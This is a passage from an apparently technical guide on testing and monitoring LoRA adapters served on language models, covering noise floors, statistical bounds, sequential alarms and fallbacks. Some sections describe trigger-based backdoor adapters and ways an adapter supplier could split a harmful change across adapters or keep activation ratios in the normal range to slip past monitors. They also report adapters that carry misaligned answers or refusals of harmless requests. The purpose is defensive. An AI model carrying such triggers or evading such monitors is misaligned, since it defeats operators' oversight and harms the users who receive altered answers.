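| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit weights | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
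| Different serving software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of eight requests instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |

The highest figure, 22, is 0.92% of the answers. When they started the 4-bit version of the larger model a third time, the count ranged from 4 to 22 depending on which two runs they compared, so a single repeat may give a misleading floor. A difference in kernel is easy to miss because, in the version they used, the software library selected the kernel according to which other packages were installed and did not report the choice.

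Other setups are noisier. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), changing only the batch size altered five or six of Qwen3-4B's 225 answers, or more than 2%, depending on the method of answering. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of each of 14 models and found that 5.37% of results flipped overall, ranging from 0% to 10.88% by model. The Engram Adapter's 7.55% is well above most of these noise levels. But the medical adapter changed 2.16% of news answers, which is no higher than the batch-size effect on the same base model, although the questions were different.

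Noise can also exceed an adapter's perturbation inside the network. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size moved a Gemma model's activations by a median of 0.49% of their length in bf16, a common 16-bit format. The Engram Adapter's average ratio was 0.08%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first may include differences that built up over several layers, while the second covers only what the adapter adds at its own sites. Still, an engineer who compares activations between separate runs could easily mistake rounding for the adapter's effect.

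KL divergence also has a floor. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) reports a floor of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence, or about 0.0003 nats per token, for Qwen3-8B when the order of additions differs. Runs that used the same kernels were identical bit for bit.

Operators can lower the noise floor in two ways. One is to calculate in 32-bit numbers, which *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends after finding that outputs varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, changing the batch size or input order altered none of 2,294 decisions at 32 bits. The other is to use kernels that always add in the same order, though in one test this cut the server's throughput to 55% of normal. A 32-bit test isolates the adapter's effect, but users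 will experience the model in its serving format, so an operator should test in both formats if resources allow.

### Comparing free-text answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two written answers can use different words and mean the same thing. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was run in two 16-bit formats to write short programs, only 26.2% of the outputs matched token for token, but the programs passed or failed the same tests in 97.6% of cases. Different wording is not always harmless, however. On school mathematics problems, the change of format made 19% of a Qwen2.5-3B model's final answers switch between right and wrong.

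Where possible, the operator should compare the two models' replies on something that software can check, such as the final number, the chosen option or the result of running the code. For advice and other prose, a person or another language model has to judge whether the two replies agree in substance. The judge should not know which model wrote which reply, and should see the pairs in random order.

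The operator also needs to measure the judge's errors. Including pairs from two runs of the base model shows how often the judge reports a difference when no adapter is involved. Including pairs that people have already found to differ shows how often it misses a real change. If the judge detects only 80% of real changes, a true rate of 1% appears as 0.8%, and the operator needs 373 prompts without a reported change instead of the 299 derived below.

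A third method avoids the problem of wording by feeding the base model's reply to both the base model and the adapted model, then comparing the probabilities they assign to each token. This shows where the adapted model would have departed from the reply, but not whether the departure would have mattered to the reader.

### From counts to bounds

Suppose the adapter changes a share p of the answers on the traffic from which the prompts come. The chance that n independently drawn prompts show no change is

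(1 − p)ⁿ

If an adapter changes the model's behaviour on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no change in 299 randomly chosen prompts is just under 5%. A test of 299 prompts with no change therefore supports an upper limit of 1% at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 prompts. As a rule of thumb, the number of prompts needed is three divided by the limit.

A rule that tolerates no changes at all also rejects many good adapters. Allowing a few changes in a larger sample gives the same protection and rejects fewer of them:

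| Changes allowed | Prompts for "at most 1%" | Prompts for "at most 0.1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 98% |

The noise floor can make the strictest rule unusable. If 0.92% of answers change between two runs of the base model, an adapter that does nothing would fail the 299-prompt test about 94% of the time. The operator then has to lower the noise floor or choose a limit above it.

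The operator must fix the sample size and the allowed count in advance, because adding prompts until the adapter passes makes a false pass more likely. Testing many versions has the same effect. If a developer submits 20 adapters that all exceed the limit, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%.

When some answers change, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would. For 30 changes in 3,000 prompts, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%, so an observed rate of exactly 1% does not support the claim that the true rate is "at most 1%". For no changes in 2,400 prompts, Blagojevich and Sunderland give an upper end of 0.15%. The one-sided calculation behind the table would give 0.12%, because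 it uses a 5% chance at the upper end instead of 2.5%.

A paired test, usually McNemar's, shows whether the adapter makes answers worse more often than it makes them better. It uses only the flips, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both directions were equally likely. Over 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model in Blagojevich and Sunderland's study made 436 answers worse and 430 better. A gap of six or more would occur by chance over 80% of the time, so there is no sign of a change in accuracy, although 866 answers flipped between right and wrong. The test can also detect an effect that the total number of flips doesn't show. The medical adapter's roughly 136 positive and 27 negative flips on news are far too uneven to be rounding noise, even though the overall flip rate is close to a plausible floor.

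All these calculations assume independent prompts. A thousand paraphrases of ten questions may provide little more information than the ten questions. If the prompts come in groups, such as several turns of one conversation, the operator should draw whole groups at random and calculate the interval from the variation between groups.

### Inputs that the sample misses

The bound covers only the traffic the operator sampled. Suppose an adapter changes 0.5% of answers on last month's requests. If 2% of next month's requests are of a new kind, and the adapter changes half the answers to those, the overall rate rises to about 1.5%. A new system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation, can shift the inputs in the same way.

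Rare inputs are a problem even when the traffic stays the same. A type of request that makes up one in 10,000 requests has only a 3% chance of appearing among 299 prompts. An overall limit of 1% would also allow the adapter to change every answer for a group that sends 1% of the requests, such as speakers of a less common language. The operator can write extra prompts for groups like this and give each its own limit, but only for groups the operator has thought of.

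Random testing is weakest against adapters with a deliberate trigger. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, built sixteen such adapters to study whether software can read their contents. Each was a rank-one LoRA on a single matrix of Qwen3.6-27B, with 22,528 parameters, less than a millionth of the model's total. Each made the model produce a harmless set phrase when the prompt contained a particular three-digit code. Across all sixteen, the phrase appeared for 183 of 192 prompts with the right code (95.3%) and 3 of 2,880 with another adapter's code (0.1%). It also appeared for 4.5% of codes that differed from the right one by a single digit.

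A tester who did not know which code was the trigger would probably find nothing. If one prompt in a hundred contains a three-digit code, and all codes are equally common, a sample of 2,995 prompts has about a 3% chance of including the trigger. Trying all 1,000 codes would find it, but a tester would have to suspect a three-digit code first. An attacker could instead use a phrase too long to find by trying every possibility.

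Inspecting the weights helped only partly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that matches a given direction in another model's activations. For the directions the adapters write, the text included the hidden phrase in 21% of samples. For the directions they read, it never included the trigger code, but when the trigger was an ordinary word, it included that word in 69% of samples. These figures are somewhat inflated because each direction has two signs and the scoring kept the better result. For an adapter from an untrusted supplier, a clean test should therefore supplement, not replace, a limit that holds on every input, such as a clip or an output cap.

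### Adapters that act on the same request

Two adapters can each pass the test alone but fail it when used together. Suppose the leading answer to every question has a margin of 0.5 over its rival, and each adapter raises the rival's score by 0.3 relative to the leader's. Neither adapter changes any answers alone, but if their effects add up, the rival gains 0.6 and every answer changes. In a real model, the effects may not add exactly. Someone who supplies both adapters could also split a harmful change between them so that neither looks suspicious.

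The operator should therefore treat each combination as a new adapter and run the whole test on it. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the server should refuse any untested combination.

Many servers hold hundreds of adapters but apply only one to each request, so the adapters' effects do not add up. Requests still share batches, however, and this can raise the noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a measurement in which up to 3.2% of answers changed when the number of simultaneous clients rose from one to 64. The test should therefore also run under a realistic load.

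### Two loose uses of "certified"

Some published methods describe a test result as a certificate. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, copies each layer of a transformer into a simpler program and runs both on recorded activations. The certificate lists the largest difference between the two, the share of tokens within a tolerance, and cryptographic fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the check. Andric also outlines similar certificates for edited models, so the method looks suitable for adapters.

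The guarantee covers only the recorded prompts, and one run on GPT-2 had only two. If those two had been a random sample, the absence of failures would show only that at most 78% of prompts fail, at 95% confidence. A layer can also count as certified with up to 6% of its tokens outside the tolerance. Andric proves a theorem that combines the layers' errors into a limit for the whole model, but it requires error limits that hold for every possible input, which the measured errors do not provide. He acknowledges this and calls the certificates empirical summaries. The fingerprints and repeatable measurements would still be useful in the record of a release test.

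PAC-Bayes bounds are statistical guarantees on a model's average loss on new data, not on how much an adapter changes its behaviour. They are calculated from the model's loss on the training data and a penalty for complexity. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) measured complexity as the number of bits needed to write down the adapter. They adapted five models that classify replies as safe or unsafe, and tested them on four benchmarks.

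The bounds for standard LoRA were vacuous (too weak to rule out anything useful) in every case. On the largest benchmark, with about 300,000 examples, the LoRAs took at least 800,000 bits, or more than two and a half bits per example. A safe-or-unsafe label carries at most one bit, so the adapter could in principle have memorised every label. Lamb and colleagues' most compact adapters can take as few as 80 bits. On the same benchmark, their certified error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%, and their measured error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

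Such a certificate bounds errors against the correct labels but does not limit how far the adapted model can depart from the base model. If the two models each misclassify 20% of replies, with no overlap, they disagree on 40%. Replacing the labels with the base model's answers would give a bound on the changed-prediction rate, but there is little reason to do this. PAC-Bayes is attractive because it saves scarce labelled data, and counting changed answers requires no labels, so an operator can run both models on fresh prompts instead.

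*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, calls an adaptation "certified safe" whenever its PAC-Bayes bound is below 1. On the thesis's scale, a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens has a loss of 1. The bounds for three LoRA-adapted Llama-2 models were between 0.82 and 0.92 when calculated over tokens, but above 1 over documents. A bound of 0.92 shows only that the model predicts text slightly better than uniform guessing. It provides no evidence about refusals, harmful answers or the adapter's effect outside its task.

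### Limits set by regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure similar to the release test. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application. If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device, its developer could use such a plan to specify which adapters it may add and which tests they must pass.

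The European Union's main threshold for modified general-purpose models is based on training compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Adapters rarely come close, since training one on ten million tokens takes roughly a millionth of the compute needed to train a base model on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold determines who must document and answer for the model, but an adapter far below it can still change many answers or contain a trigger.

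## Monitoring an adapter in service

A release test covers only the traffic the operator sampled. Once the adapter is in service, the operator can keep measuring it on real requests and reduce or remove its effect if the measurements change.

### What to record, and at what cost

Suppose a server handles 20,000 conversations a day, each with one reply and about 500 tokens in all, or ten million tokens a day. A sensible plan takes cheap measurements everywhere and expensive ones on a sample:

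| Measurement | Share of traffic | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Gate values and perturbation-to-activation ratios | Every token | Two vector lengths per site |
| KL divergence from the base model | 5% of conversations | One pass of the base model over the finished text |
| Full paired answers | 1% of conversations | A second reply, and a judge to compare the two |

The first row requires a server that keeps the adapter's term separate. With 36 sites and two bytes per number, a day's gate values and ratios take up about 1.4 GB. Storing a summary for each conversation takes far less space.

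The second row is cheaper than it may seem, because a model can read a finished text in one pass but has to write a reply token by token. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, timed the base model Qwen3-1.7B at 38 milliseconds for 700 tokens, 88 for 2,048 and 413 for 8,192. With an adapter, the same model took about 2.8 seconds to answer a school mathematics problem in at most 160 tokens. Scoring a short reply therefore takes less than 2% of the time needed to write another. (The gap is smaller on a busy server, which writes many replies in parallel.)

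### Which text the base model should score

Computing per-token KL divergence requires running both models on the same text. In service, the base model should score the adapted model's reply, because the user received that text. If the adapted model samples its replies, the per-token values add up, on average, to KL(adapted‖base) for the whole reply, the direction Cohen and colleagues recommend for safety.

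Scoring the base model's replies instead of the adapted model's could miss harmful output. If the base model refuses a dangerous request and the adapted model complies, the comparison covers only the refusal and leaves out the instructions the adapted model gave.

An exact value requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 300 KB per position, so rerunning both models over the finished text is easier than storing the probabilities. The base model must process the conversation from the start with its own weights. If it reuses keys and values that the adapted model computed, some of the adapter's effect appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

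This method doesn't show what the base model would have answered. Suppose the adapted model starts its reply with "Yes" with 99% probability, while the base model gives "Yes" only 1% and would say "No". The divergence at that token is about 4.5 nats. Once "Yes" is in the text, the base model may give nearly the same probabilities as the adapted model for the explanation that follows, in which case the average over 500 tokens is only about 0.009 nats. The operator should therefore record the largest token divergence in each reply as well as the total. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored fixed answers after recorded reasoning and similarly warned that such scores do not predict how freely written answers would change. For this reason, the plan includes a smaller sample of full paired answers.

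### From a measurement to a monitor

In their study of perturbations, Hu and colleagues also write that a diagnostic needs a defined target, suitable negative cases, a threshold, and rates of false positives and false negatives measured under realistic access before it can serve as a monitor. Their method correctly predicted whether a small internal change would raise or lower the score of a given answer for 73 of 82 questions (89%). They warn that this is not a detection rate, because they had already selected the cases and the method needs a paired reference run for each one.

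A monitor for an adapter could be designed to detect replies to general requests where the adapter changed the substance of the reply. The negative cases are replies where the adapter was active but did not change the substance. To measure how often the monitor is wrong, the operator needs examples of both kinds, labelled by people or by a tested judge. If the adapter changes the substance of 1% of the 20,000 daily replies, and the monitor flags 80% of these and 2% of the others, it raises 160 correct alarms and 396 false ones a day.

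Using the margin as well as the size of the perturbation should improve these rates. Hu and colleagues tried to predict which rewordings of an exam question would make Qwen3-32B switch from a right answer to a wrong one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the margin alone scored 0.869. Adding the size of the internal difference and its growth through the later layers raised the score to 0.907. An operator would have to repeat the test with adapters, since this one used only rewordings.

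Thresholds for single tokens produce too many alarms. If the limit is the 99.9th percentile of the ratio on ordinary tokens, one ordinary token in a thousand exceeds it by definition. At ten million tokens a day, that is 10,000 alarms a day when nothing is wrong. The operator therefore has to pool evidence across tokens, and there are three useful ways to do so.

The operator counts the tokens above the limit in each conversation. The average count is 0.5, and if these tokens occurred independently, about three conversations a day would have five or more. But they cluster, because a gate may stay open for a whole phrase, so the operator should set the alarm threshold for this count from recorded conversations. Two weeks of normal traffic provide 280,000 conversations, and a threshold at the 99.99th percentile of their counts gives about two alarms a day.

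Monitoring each user group separately can reveal changes that are easy to overlook in the overall count. Suppose speakers of one language send 1% of the tokens, and their daily count of high ratios rises from 100 to 300. The overall count rises only from 10,000 to 10,200. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A single monitor for all topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge checked 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic did. Each extra monitor adds another chance of a false alarm, so Li divides the permitted error rate among them.

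**By time.** Hourly totals can reveal a sudden change, such as one that follows a software update.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the operator tests the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Li applied a standard test with a 5% error rate after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm.

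Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. One way to build such a test is to imagine betting against the claim that the adapter changes at most 1% of answers:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each paired answer, multiply the stake by 3 if the answer changed and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, if it did not.
3. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

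If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the rate is lower, the stake tends to shrink. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the operator checks it. Three changed answers among the first 17 would raise the alarm. If the true rate is 3%, an alarm takes roughly 250 paired answers on average, or a little over a day at 200 a day.

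After a long quiet period, the stake is so small that a new problem takes much longer to detect. The operator can start a fresh test every week, but this could cause up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average (52 × 5%).

The guarantee also depends on the claim being true at every step, given everything observed so far. An average of 1% over the month is not enough if some days have much higher rates. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored small adapters that corrected time-series forecasts. The monitor's 5% limit depended on a similar assumption, that the order of the scores carried no information, but on real data the monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs. Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on synthetic data without drift, so the system's own scores broke the assumption. Han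 and Qu did not isolate which part of the system was responsible.

A language-model adapter with frozen weights does not keep learning in service, but tokens in one conversation are still closely related. The operator should therefore apply the test to randomly chosen conversations. Before doing so, the operator should replay a period when the adapter worked normally and count the false alarms.

### Has the traffic changed, or the adapter?

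A rise in the ratio or the changed-prediction rate may only mean that users are asking different questions. Li solved a similar problem, in which a quality score could fall because the product got worse or because the model judging it changed. Li's monitor has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. When the judge was silently replaced with another version, the monitor identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs.

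For an adapter, the operator can run both models every day on a fixed set of prompts:

| Live traffic | Adapted model on fixed prompts | Base model on fixed prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | Steady | Different requests |
| Changed | Changed | Steady | Wrong adapter version, scale or gate setting |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Base model, software or hardware |

The operator needs to check the model on the fixed prompts often, because otherwise the live monitor may raise an alarm before these checks show the cause. They can still miss a change that affects only other kinds of request. It also helps to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the loaded adapter with that of the tested one, since frozen weights change only if someone replaces or damages them. If the cause is a change in traffic, the adapter may still be doing harm, so the operator should repeat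 the release test on the new requests.

Customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface can still test its outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and compares the distribution of the replies with an earlier one. It detected changes of model, compression and serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

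Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Hourly checks cost an estimated $0.14 a year. Over four months, they watched 189 services and flagged 37 suspected changes. They flagged a change only if the shift exceeded a fixed minimum size and was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average.

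Changes made by LoRA were hard to detect with any of the methods Chauvin and colleagues compared. After 256 training steps, a LoRA had moved the weights about as far as a single step of full retraining. But the researchers used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in the NB-LoRA experiments described earlier, so ordinary adapters may be easier to detect. Neither test identifies the cause of a change. For example, one of the Stability Monitor's alarms was for a provider that had switched hardware after a machine failed.

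### Scaling down, switching off and falling back

Before release, the operator should decide how to respond to each kind of alarm. The mildest response is to scale the adapter down. Halving a small adapter's scale roughly halves its perturbation, but it doesn't necessarily halve the number of changed answers, so the half-strength version needs its own release test.

If the server keeps the adapter's weights separate from the base model's, switching the adapter off for new conversations gives exactly the base model. Servers with many adapters usually keep them separate anyway. *CaraServe* (2024) explains that one copy of the base model can hold only one merged adapter at a time, so merging *n* adapters takes *n* copies. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a service that ran 25 adapted versions of Mistral-7B for thousands of users on a single GPU. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) describes a design in which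 a mask gives the selected adapter a weight of 1 and every other adapter 0, so switching one off means changing a single entry.

A merged adapter has no such switch, because the server stores only the sum W + sBA. Subtracting sBA may not restore W exactly. In the 16-bit format described earlier, a base weight of 0.0001 plus an update of 0.75 rounds to 0.75, and subtracting the update leaves zero. The safe method is to load a clean copy of the base weights, so the operator should keep one ready.

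Aircraft engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one when a limit is exceeded. For an adapter, the base model is the natural fallback, because it is already in memory and the operator has already accepted its behaviour. But the base model may do the adapter's task badly. In Rajput's tests, the adapted model solved 54.4% of school mathematics problems and the base model solved 8.4%, partly because the base model reached the 160-token limit on every question. A fallback therefore needs its own prompt, length limit and test.

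An automatic response can also do more damage than the problem it is meant to fix. In Han and Qu's study, each alarm made the forecasting adapter learn faster and partly reset its internal state. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the error to about 12 times its level without the monitor. They point out that the alternative tests they considered do not provide a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong. Switching one user group to a tested base model until someone has reviewed the evidence comes much closer to limiting that harm than retraining the adapter automatically.

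### What remains in the cache

Switching an adapter off in the middle of a conversation is harder because the cached keys and values still come from the adapted model. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained LoRAs for 12 tasks on each of three models and gave the adapted models' caches to the unmodified base models. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally carried over, while skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not. An operator who switches an adapter off without clearing the cache may therefore lose the skill and keep an unwanted habit.

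Harmful tendencies can also carry over through the cache. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and never before it. When the base model generated the text but the adapted model supplied the cache for every token, the rate was 4.8%. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially the last token of the prompt. In the Qwen models, misalignment did not carry over if the base model processed that token, so switching the adapter off between turns may be safer than switching it off halfway through a reply.

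The reliable remedy is to recompute the conversation with the base model. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveLoRA*, timed this kind of recomputation after an adapter update on a three-billion-parameter model. It took about 41 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens and 919 for 32,700. Their method cuts the longer time to 18 milliseconds, but it works only for adapters that are confined to the last layer and keep their A matrices for keys and values fixed. The server stores Ax for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from the new B, so setting every B to zero should restore the base model's cache. Huang and colleagues did not test how well such restricted adapters learn.

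*Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids part of the problem by leaving the base model's keys and values unchanged for all text before the adapter is invoked, so only the tokens after that point need recomputing. But clearing the cache doesn't remove the words the adapter has already written. If an earlier reply contains bad advice, the base model will still read it as part of the conversation, so a serious alarm may require a new conversation or a correction.

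### Failures found only after the harm

Monitoring a sample of replies always lets some changed answers reach users before the alarm. Suppose the changed-prediction rate rises to 3% and the operator compares 1% of replies. The betting test needs roughly 250 comparisons to detect the change, and by then the server has sent about 25,000 replies, about 750 of them changed. Checking more replies shortens the delay, but the first changed answer still reaches a user before it can contribute to an alarm.

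A hidden trigger is worse, because one use may be enough to cause harm. A triggered request has a 1% chance of falling in the sample of paired answers. The server records the ratio for every token, but an attacker can design the adapter to keep its ratios within the usual range. If the reply makes the software send a payment or delete a file, switching the adapter off afterwards does not undo the action.

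For requests like these, the server can hold the reply until the base model has scored it. At Rajput's speeds, scoring adds only tens of milliseconds to a short reply, but the user can no longer read the text as the model generates it. The check also flags only replies to which the base model assigns a low probability. A wrong dose that is probable under both models will pass, and the hospital may learn of it weeks later from a patient's record. To trace other patients who received similar advice, the hospital needs a log of which adapter version and scale produced each reply.
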